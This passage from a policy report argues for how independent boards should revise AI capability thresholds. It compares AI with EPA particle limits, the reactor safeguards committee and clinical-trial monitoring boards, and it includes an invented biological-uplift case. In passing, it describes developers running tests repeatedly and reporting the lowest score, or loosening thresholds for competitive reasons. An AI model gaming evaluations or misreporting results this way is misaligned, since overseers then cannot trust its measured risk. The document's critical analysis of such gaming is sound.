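| 1997 | 15, the first such limit | Most experts wanted a limit but disagreed on the number | The limit survived years of lawsuits |
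| 2006 | 15 kept | 13 to 14 | A court sent it back to the EPA in 2009 |
| 2012 | 12 | 11 to 13 | A court upheld it in 2014 |
| 2020 | 12 kept | Split | The EPA reopened the question in 2021 |
| 2024 | 9 | Unanimous that 12 was too high; majority for 8 to 10, minority for 10 to 11 | A court upheld it in June 2026 |

The limit of 15 rested largely on two studies that followed American adults for years. The Six Cities study of 1993 tracked about 8,000 people and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A much larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers found a similar pattern two years later.

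In 2006 EPA Administrator Stephen Johnson kept the limit at 15 against the committee's advice. Three years later, in *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 would protect health. The court left the limit in force while the EPA reconsidered, and the agency didn't lower it until 2012, six years after rejecting the advice. By then newer studies had found harm in places with cleaner air. The EPA chose 12, somewhat below the lowest long-term average in its key studies, and the court accepted that method. The EPA's duty to explain its decision mattered because a court could reject the explanation. OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety group's advice on a threshold without any such review.

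The next two decisions depended heavily on how officials read a set of studies. In 2020 the committee was split between members who thought the link between particles and death too uncertain to justify a change and others who pointed to studies that had found harm below 12. The Administrator sided with the first group, partly because the mean concentrations in the main American studies that used air monitors averaged 13.5, which is above 12. But an average can hide a study that found harm below the limit. If one study finds harm in places averaging 10 and another in places averaging 17, their mean is also 13.5, and a limit of 12 looks cautious even though the first study found harm at 10.

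In 2024 a new Administrator looked instead at the recent study that had found harm at the lowest long-term average, 9.3, and the EPA set the limit just below that, at 9. The EPA also gave weight to studies that estimate exposure by combining monitor readings with computer models, a method it considered an advance. The newer studies controlled better for other possible causes of death and were less sensitive to errors in their statistical models. One member who had wanted to keep the limit at 12 in the earlier review now agreed that it was too high.

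By the definitions used for AI thresholds, the move from 12 to 9 was partly a correction, because better studies had arrived, and partly a choice about how much risk to tolerate, because the Administrator also adopted a more cautious rule for reading the studies. The Administrator had the authority to make both changes at once, and the court did not find that 9 was the only number the evidence could support. A company could similarly loosen a threshold without changing any measurement, by switching from its most worrying test result to an average of all its results.

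### A revision outside the five-year cycle

The EPA made the 2024 change outside its regular review. It had supplemented its 2019 assessment of the science instead of writing a new one, and industry groups argued that the law required a full review every time. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because requiring one would stop the agency from responding promptly to new research. Before 2024, the regular cycle produced decisions on particles nine, six and eight years apart. A later Administrator could use the same process to raise a limit, but would have to give reasons that satisfied the same court.

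After taking office in 2025, the Trump administration first told the court that it would replace the EPA's 2024 fine particulate matter standard. In November it asked the judges to strike the rule down instead. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes this as part of a broader pattern of asking courts to cancel rules so that agencies can avoid the public process for changing them. The judges unanimously refused on 26 June 2026, and they listed the committee's unanimous advice among the good reasons for the 2024 limit. Seventeen months earlier, the administration had dismissed the members who gave that advice, but their published reasons still helped to protect the limit.

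A limit that stays in force may still not be applied. The EPA missed its legal deadline for identifying the areas that breach the new limit, and those areas don't have to plan their clean-up until the EPA identifies them. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reported that a federal judge had ordered the agency in July to finish by 6 February 2027, and that the limit of 9 was still in force on 7 November. Business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to review the limit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (28 August 2026). In their petition, the states contest both the EPA's power to revise limits between regular reviews and the ban on considering cost.

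### A conflict rule that removed one kind of expert

On 31 October 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred holders of EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. There was a reasonable argument for this, since a scientist who depends on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. But Pruitt did not bar scientists who worked for companies the EPA regulates, so the rule mostly affected academics. EPA grants are hard to win and often go to research on new problems. Legal briefs described in Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) argued that the ban therefore excluded many of the leading specialists.

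Opponents of the EPA's ban on grantees serving as science advisers brought three lawsuits. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York found that the EPA had given no reason for abandoning its long-standing practice and had no evidence that grants had biased its advisers. In April the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had failed "to consider an important aspect of the problem" by ignoring how the ban would affect its duty to use good science (quoted in E&E News, *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*). In June, Reilly (2020) reported in *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels* that the EPA had decided not to continue the legal fight. The agency accepted that any future ban would need a formal ethics regulation and the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics.

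The court victory had little effect on the particle review. EPA said the ruling did not change who currently sat on its committees, and the Clean Air committee had already given its split advice. Nobody can know what a committee chosen without the ban would have recommended, but a conflict rule can affect a decision even if a court later throws the rule out.

A fair conflict rule would treat similar financial ties alike, regardless of who the funder is. If an AI developer's rule for its review board excluded researchers with grants from AI safety charities but admitted consultants who worked for the developer's business partners, it would appear to prevent bias while favouring the industry. Requiring reasons and evidence before a new conflict rule takes effect would expose this problem sooner than a lawsuit can.

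### Disbanding, dismissal and empty seats

The committee's seven members can't cover every discipline that bears on air pollution, so the EPA had long appointed panels of specialists to help them. In October 2018, the agency disbanded the panel on particles in the middle of the review. The following April, the committee's members, by then all Trump appointees, asked the EPA to restore the panel or appoint another with similar expertise. The EPA gave them a pool of consultants instead.

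According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group*, the dismissed specialists met as an independent panel in 2019 and sent the EPA their recommendations. They proposed a limit between 8 and 10, the same range that a majority of the official committee later supported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lianne Sheppard, who chaired the later committee, had also sat on the independent panel. Still, the panel put a well-argued alternative on the public record when the official committee was short of expertise.

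In March 2021 President Biden's EPA Administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee. He reappointed two of its members to the new one, according to The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*. On 28 January 2025 the acting Administrator, James Payne, again dismissed every member to "reset" the committee, according to *EPA fires science advisers* (Reilly, 2025). The EPA later said it wanted to reverse the politicisation of its advisory boards under Biden.

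This time the seats stayed empty for more than thirteen months, although the agency had a list of 64 nominees by July 2025. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) lists employees of a steelmaker and a producer of industrial carbon among the members, along with two state officials. The chair, Tony Cox, is a consultant who also led the committee during the review that kept the limit at 12. None of the seven members is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). The law requires a physician but doesn't specify what kind, and the one appointed is an eye doctor. Earlier holders of that seat had studied how air pollution affects health (Joselow, 2026, *Eye Doctor Named Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback*). The new committee held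 its first public meeting in July 2026, almost eighteen months after the dismissals.

Academics took 21 of the 37 seats on the EPA's broader Science Advisory Board in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026), so the administration did not exclude them everywhere. The struggle over the Clean Air committee may be fiercer because its advice carries so much weight in court. Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC*, a lawyer's commentary, calls agreement with the committee "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review." The 2020 and 2024 rules fit this claim only loosely, since the committee was divided over the exact number both times. But if the claim is even roughly right, a strong duty to answer a board also gives officials a strong reason to choose its members.

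The Administrator could end members' two- or three-year terms at any time, so the terms did not protect them. Longer, staggered terms would help only if the Administrator also needed a stated cause, such as misconduct, to remove a member. With seven seats and one seven-year term ending each year, a new Administrator would have to wait until the fourth year to appoint a majority. The committee would also need a deadline for filling vacancies, and perhaps a rule that members stay until their successors arrive, since an official who can't dismiss a board may otherwise leave its seats empty.

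Protection from dismissal has a drawback. Regan could argue that the 2021 committee was partly the product of an unlawful ban, and a rule against removal would have kept its members in place for years. Protection still seems less risky than letting every new administration replace the committee, especially if an independent body appoints some of the members. The two purges came less than four years apart, and an AI company with the power to dismiss its whole review board could do so at any time.

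### The reactor committee and the value of publication

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. In 1956 the committee told the commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that too little was known to be sure that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, could operate there without endangering the public. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld the report and allowed construction to begin. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports on licence applications public.

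Fermi 1 partially melted down in 1966 after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, with no known harm to the public. The accident doesn't prove that the commission should have refused the permit. The stronger objection is that the public and Congress couldn't judge the commission's decision without knowing about the warning.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints for four-year terms. They serve part-time and, under federal conflict-of-interest law, withdraw from cases in which they have a financial stake. The committee reviews applications to build and run power reactors and advises on proposed safety standards. The commission can issue a licence over the committee's objections, but those objections are part of the public record.

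The committee has influenced policy without a veto. In the mid-1960s it warned that a molten core in one of the larger reactors then on order might break through the containment building. At the committee's urging, the Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force on the problem in 1966, and regulators came to emphasize emergency cooling much more. The advisers had initiated a change in what counted as safe enough, which is harder for a board to do if it may only comment on other people's proposals.

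On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It ordered the staff and functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cut to "the minimum necessary" for its legal duties, and told the committee to concentrate on licensing questions that are "truly novel or noteworthy". There is a case for narrowing the reviews, since the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident also thought the committee should no longer have to review every application. But that commission also wanted to strengthen the committee's staff and let it start rule-making on safety problems it had found, and the 2025 order does neither.

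Only Congress can abolish the committee or cancel reviews that the law requires, so the order could do neither. It could take away anything the law did not require. A founding document for an AI board should therefore establish the board and also specify its staff, its budget and its right to choose topics. Telling an AI board to review only novel cases would also save it little work, since each new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

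### Committees that see the results first

A *data monitoring committee* monitors a clinical trial while it is running. It is the closest of the three to the arrangements at AI companies, because the sponsor of the trial, often a drug company, usually appoints and pays the members. It lasts only as long as the trial. American regulations require such a committee only for some emergency research in which patients can't consent, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends one for large trials in which patients may die or become seriously ill.

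Most committees that monitor clinical trials have a few doctors and at least one statistician. In guidance from 2006, the FDA advises sponsors to avoid appointing people with a serious financial stake in the result or doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial. It also warns that people with strong views on the treatment may have an intellectual conflict of interest. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides.

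The committee has influence because it sees interim results that the sponsor, doctors and patients don't. In a blinded trial, patients and their doctors don't know who is getting the drug. A separate statistician shows the committee the results for each group, but the sponsor doesn't see them until the trial ends. Sponsors who saw these results early might change the trial to suit themselves, or stop it when chance had made the drug look good.

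Committees have to guard against the same temptation, so the trial's designers fix the stopping rules in advance. If a drug has no effect and researchers check for a difference five times as the data accumulate, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common remedy, keeps the overall risk at 5% and makes early stopping very hard. With five checks, it requires a result that chance would produce about 0.0005% of the time at the first check, 0.13% at the second and 4.1% at the last. Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, much as an AI board should need less evidence to tighten an action limit than to loosen it.

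AI testing has a similar weakness. With the action limit of 33.6 in the earlier example, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 23%. A developer can prevent this by deciding how many runs to do and how to combine their scores before it sees any results.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why an independent monitoring board is worth having even when experts feel sure. Doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. In 1989 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs early. Of 730 patients on those drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo. The drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, but they had also killed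 patients. Capability thresholds also rely on a measurable substitute for the harm that matters, and nobody can run a trial to check whether that substitute is misleading.

Sponsors follow this kind of advice even when it is very expensive. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug on which Pfizer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended its development within days. Although the advice looks voluntary, a company that ignored such a warning would face pressure from regulators, hospital ethics committees and lawsuits. An AI developer that overrides a reviewer faces much less pressure.

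Developers could borrow part of the method. An outside board could hold secret test questions and see the scores before the managers who want to release the model do. Full blinding is impossible because the developer's staff use the model every day and can judge its abilities themselves, but they could still commit to an action limit before learning the score.

### Where the comparison breaks down

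All three boards work alongside public authorities that can act on a warning. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In the four older industries, government agencies generally define acceptable risk, companies must show that they meet the definition, and inspections continue after a product is in use. AI companies mostly define acceptable risk for themselves, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice. An advisory board that works well under a regulator may achieve much less without one.

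The older industries did not always have such systems. Behrens and Özcan observe that strict rules often followed a disaster: drug regulation tightened after thalidomide, and the United States passed a dam-safety law in 1978 after several dams failed. Mature systems also don't always rely on exact numbers. American nuclear regulation uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This is a goal for judging risk studies, so an operator that exceeds it doesn't automatically lose its licence. Britain's regulator puts more weight on whether each operator has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

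The evidence differs even more between AI and the older fields. Air monitors measure fine particles in the same units year after year, and researchers can compare death rates between cleaner and dirtier cities. Nuclear engineers have few meltdowns to study, but they can estimate the risk for a whole plant from long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Drug trials can compare people who took a drug with people who didn't. AI evaluators have test scores, some studies of how much a model helps people, and very little data on the catastrophes that the thresholds are meant to prevent. They can't estimate risk from component failures as nuclear engineers do, because there is no list of a model's parts with known failure rates.

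AI also changes far faster. The EPA's shortened process for setting the limit of 9 took almost three years, from June 2021 to March 2024, and the pollutant stayed the same. METR's time-horizon measure of AI capability, at its 2025 pace, would have grown about fourteenfold while the Clean Air committee's seats were empty.

Data monitoring committees can act within days because they know in advance which outcome to count and how high a count should worry them. An AI board could do something similar for cyberattacks, but it can't wait to count deaths before deciding whether a model makes a biological attack more likely.

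## How a threshold revision would run, step by step

A review board for AI thresholds could set its procedure before anyone proposes a particular revision, as a clinical trial's monitoring committee does. A full procedure would have eight steps. Judging by published rules, no developer or government follows all eight, but most of the steps exist somewhere in some form.

| Step | Where something similar exists | What is missing for AI thresholds |
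|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yearly framework reviews under the EU code and Californian law | Saturated tests and better methods as explicit triggers |
| Evidence file | Anthropic's risk reports | A file on each proposed change to a threshold |
| Independent replication | METR's own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | A repeat measurement before a limit rises |
| Classification as correction or relaxation | No published example | The whole step |
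| Comment | American air-quality rules; California's review of its definitions | Comment on developers' own thresholds |
| Decision with reasons and dissents | Air-quality advice that the EPA must answer | A similar duty for developers |
| Transition | Clean-up deadlines after a new air-quality limit | Deadlines for models already on the market |
| Date of next review | Yearly under the EU code | A date for each threshold, depending on how fast its test is ageing |

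### What starts a revision

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows when current rules require a developer to review its framework. It is a template for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and partly on California's law, and METR does not present it as an ideal. Besides the yearly review, the developer must reassess its framework if a planned change in how it builds models could make the risk unacceptable, or if the risk has changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective. A serious incident or near miss also triggers a review, even if it involved another company's similar model.

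These examples don't include saturated tests or better methods of measurement. The general wording could cover both, because the developer must also review the framework whenever it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. But that leaves the developer to decide when a test has stopped working. A board could instead write triggers that any outsider can check. It might open a review when a model completes 90% of a test's tasks, or when a controlled trial gives a result well outside the range predicted from the test.

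Some requests to revise a threshold stem from competition rather than measurement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). A board should treat a request on those grounds as a relaxation, regardless of any test results submitted with it.

A better method may call for a different kind of threshold as well as a different number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends, as one of its eight principles, that policymakers be able to replace a threshold's metric, such as training compute, as well as update its value, because either can go out of date. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, and more than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft. Many of them stressed that thresholds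 have to change with circumstances.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest asking how early anyone can measure a quantity, how far people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify the result. They were mainly discussing thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, but the same questions apply to risk thresholds. A written virology test does fairly well on all three. A laboratory trial is slow, expensive and hard to repeat, but comes much closer to measuring the harm itself.

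A board can use one metric to recalibrate another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes this for limits on training compute. An expert panel would meet regularly and adjust the limit when a model matched earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. The panel would add a substantial safety margin while such tests remain imprecise. For biological risk, a board could use occasional trials with human participants to check what a score on a cheap written test means.

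### What belongs in the evidence file

The file should contain the raw results, the size of the error, the known faults of the method, and a list of the models that would change band. It also has to specify what the researchers measured. In work on biological risk, the usual word for this is *uplift*, which most often means a change in what people can do because they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity it estimates.

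*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a file could settle these questions beforehand. The paper concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Much of the team worked at Amazon, which also develops models. They defined in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and how much help counts as material uplift. One group of participants planned an attack with a model's help, another used only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched an expert's, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

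The team also distinguished early warning signs from confirmed findings. A board could do the same, treating a warning sign as grounds for a temporary limit and a confirmed finding as grounds for a permanent one.

Leading AI models have outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those tests seem to have exaggerated how much the models could help a novice in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models without safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

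This trial is too imprecise to justify a developer raising an action limit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled a novice's chances. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. More skilled users might have gained more, since 40% of the people with AI never gave a model an image.

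Different kinds of evidence are hard to combine. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and computer tasks. A board that averaged those results with laboratory results would be mixing measurements of different abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly and recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise.

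Developers already make release decisions on much thinner evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether novices planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus got more help from the company's Beam model than from Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial included no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection reasonably treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. But comparing each new model only with its rivals can lead to risk creep, so a file should also include a comparison with people working without AI.

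Even a large trial measures only part of the risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack causes. A trial with novices mainly provides evidence about the chance of success. The paper recommends that all developers share minimum thresholds and a common way of measuring them, but it found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical minimum. A real board that chose a number would therefore have to defend it partly as a judgement.

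### A trial that contradicts the benchmark

In an invented example, a board has decided that a model may at most double a novice's chance of completing a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles making a virus. Trials with novices are too slow to run for every model, so the board gives each model a written test instead. Earlier research suggested that a model that scores 50 doubles a novice's chances. The test has a standard error of 4 points and the board tolerates a 5% chance of missing a model at the threshold, so the guard-band formula puts the action limit at 43.4. In January 2027, model A scores 41 and model B scores 36, and both go on sale without extra safeguards.

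On 1 March, a university reports a trial of model A with 400 novices. Of the 200 people with the model, 36 complete the exercise, compared with 16 of the 200 without it. The model has multiplied a novice's chance of completing the exercise by 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.9. The written test had suggested that model A was well short of doubling that chance.

The board issues an interim order on 8 March. The order treats model A's score of 41 as the threshold and subtracts the same margin for error, which lowers the action limit to 34.4. Both models now score above that limit. Their developers have two weeks to add filters for dangerous biology, though vetted laboratories can apply for exemptions. The order expires on 8 September unless the board confirms it.

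This transition works because customers reach both models through the developers' own servers. A developer can't add filters to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so for models with downloadable weights, the board would have to set a wider safety margin before release.

The board draws a second laboratory by lot from an approved list. The laboratory registers its success criteria and repeats the trial with 600 novices. This time 39 of 300 people with the model succeed, compared with 24 of 300 without it, a ratio of about 1.6. The first result attracted attention partly because it was high, so a lower second result isn't surprising. Together, the trials give a ratio of about 1.9. With the same 5% allowance for error, the true ratio could be as high as 2.5.

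On 5 July the board publishes its evidence file and proposes to keep the limit of 34.4 but start using the written test as a screen. A developer whose model scores above the limit can have the safeguards lifted if trials show, with the same 5% allowance, that the model doesn't double a novice's chances. The tolerated uplift and the tolerated chance of a miss stay the same, so the board classifies the change as a correction, which it can decide itself.

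The public has until 4 August to comment. Model A's developer argues that its product helps vaccine researchers and that the board should tolerate a tripling instead of a doubling. That would relax the threshold, so the board sends the request to the responsible government authority with published advice and leaves it out of its own decision.

The board adopts the correction on 25 August by five votes to two. The dissenters write that the best estimate is below a doubling, so the limit should be a few points higher. The majority replies that the trials can't rule out a doubling. The board schedules its next review for 1 March 2028.

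Model B's developer meanwhile runs a trial with 1,000 novices. Of the 500 with the model, 46 succeed, compared with 40 of the 500 without it. The ratio is 1.15 and, with the usual allowance for sampling error, could be as high as 1.6. Because this result would loosen the restrictions on the model, the board first has another laboratory repeat the trial. The second result agrees, and the safeguards are removed in April 2028.

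| Date | Action limit | Model A (scores 41) | Model B (scores 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 43.4 | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| March 2027 | 34.4, temporary | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| August 2027 | 34.4, with trials as a way out | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| April 2028 | 34.4, with trials as a way out | Safeguards | No extra safeguards |

The schedule is optimistic. Few novices succeed, so small trials provide little information. The two trials of model A therefore involve more than six times as many people as the trial by Hong and colleagues. A board could start a replication within weeks only if it already had laboratories under contract, ethical approval and money set aside.

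### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

Legitimate biologists who used model B worked under needless restrictions for about a year, because the board could tighten a threshold in a week but needed months to loosen one. One argument for using the same rules in both directions is that the guard band already accounts for a missed danger being worse than a needless restriction. If the board also demands more evidence for loosening, it may count the same concern twice.

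Rules that only tighten would do more damage. Suppose the right limit stays at 43.4, and each year a new study estimates it with a standard error of 4 points. A board that adopts only the estimates below its current limit will end up with the lowest one, which will average about 37.2 after ten studies. If the test also has a standard error of 4 points, a harmless model with a true score of 35 will trigger safeguards 29% of the time at a limit of 37.2, compared with 2% at 43.4.

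Developers would also lose a reason to improve their tests, because a better test could only bring them more restrictions. They might run fewer trials, or abandon the framework once its limits became absurd. A board could never correct a threshold set too low as a precaution when evidence was scarce.

One reason for unequal rules is that the tests tend to understate what models can do, and another is that nobody can undo an attack. A third is that a developer proposing a revision can choose which studies to submit and when, so the evidence a board sees will probably favour loosening. Anthropic applies a mild form of unequal rules to the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to achieve it.

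These arguments mainly support making it faster to tighten a limit than to loosen one, and give less support for holding the two changes to different final standards. A board could tighten a limit temporarily on one credible study but require replication before making any change permanent, in either direction. It should also have to decide on any request to loosen a limit by a deadline, perhaps six months after receiving a complete file, because otherwise it could keep every limit tight by never reaching a decision.

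### Evidence that is too sensitive to publish

Much of the evidence on biological risk could help an attacker, but the public seldom needs the most dangerous details to judge a revision. Hong and colleagues published their completion rates, margins of error and success criteria. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. A review board should leave decisions about publication to people with no stake in the result, because an industry association might prefer to keep an alarming result private.

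METR's template offers a workable procedure for anything a developer withholds. The developer describes what kind of material it has removed and why, keeps the original for five years, and gives all the removed text to an independent expert, who comments on whether the cuts were appropriate. The EU's AI Office still receives a complete copy of the framework. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, at least in general terms.

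A review board would have to go further, because it bases its decisions on the hidden material. Some members would need security clearance, and the published decision should record how many members had read the full file. The public version could leave out laboratory protocols and test questions but should still include the old and new limits, the number of participants, the error and the models affected.

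Dangerous information and trade secrets also need different rules. Board members with clearance can read protocols that are too dangerous to publish. A developer can withhold commercial data from the board, but it shouldn't then be able to use that data to justify a higher limit. An interim order to tighten a limit could rest on secret evidence for a few months, provided the developer learns enough about the evidence to respond.

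### Whether a board could keep up

A practical objection is that the process takes too long. The invented case takes almost six months from the first trial to the final decision. Real reviews are also slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took eleven weeks inside the company, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after their trial began. Developers released two new sets of models during that trial.

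Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, about 34 days apart on average. A board that began a six-month review of the first version would have finished in late August, after Anthropic had published the other four. Anthropic also went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos 5.2 in November, with at least three models in between, or roughly one new model every ten weeks.

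The comparison is partly misleading, because a threshold applies to every new model until the test behind it stops working, so a board doesn't need to review it at each release. A board is also meant to slow some revisions down. Anthropic could have waited two months to clarify how its research threshold treats AI tools that only offset a slowdown. But a board can't wait that long when a test turns out to have missed a danger.

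One reply is *standing delegation*, in which the board or a public authority lets technical staff make certain changes without a vote. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 when it stopped specifying evaluations in its policy, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its directors to approve each one in advance. A board's staff could replace a saturated test or recalculate a guard band using a fixed formula, as long as no model moved to a lower band as a result. Many small technical changes can still add up to a looser standard, so the board should check their combined effect at least once a year.

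Interim orders are the best answer when the danger is urgent. OpenAI once moved that fast on its own, announcing that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities the day after it reached that conclusion. It had placed its earlier models one level lower. A board with the power to make such a classification could act just as fast, but would sometimes restrict a harmless model because of a misleading first study.

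Automatic expiry limits the downside of a temporary order by forcing the board to confirm it or let it lapse. It also gives developers a reason to delay, because withholding access to a model may prevent a replication from finishing in time. The expiry period should therefore pause whenever a developer delays the replication.

Expiry is useful for loosened limits too. If a raised limit lapses on a fixed date, the stricter one returns unless the developer shows that the evidence still holds for its newest models. The date should depend on how quickly the test goes out of date. At the pace METR measured in 2025, the length of tasks that models can complete roughly triples in six months, so a raised limit on autonomous capabilities probably shouldn't last more than six months without new tests.
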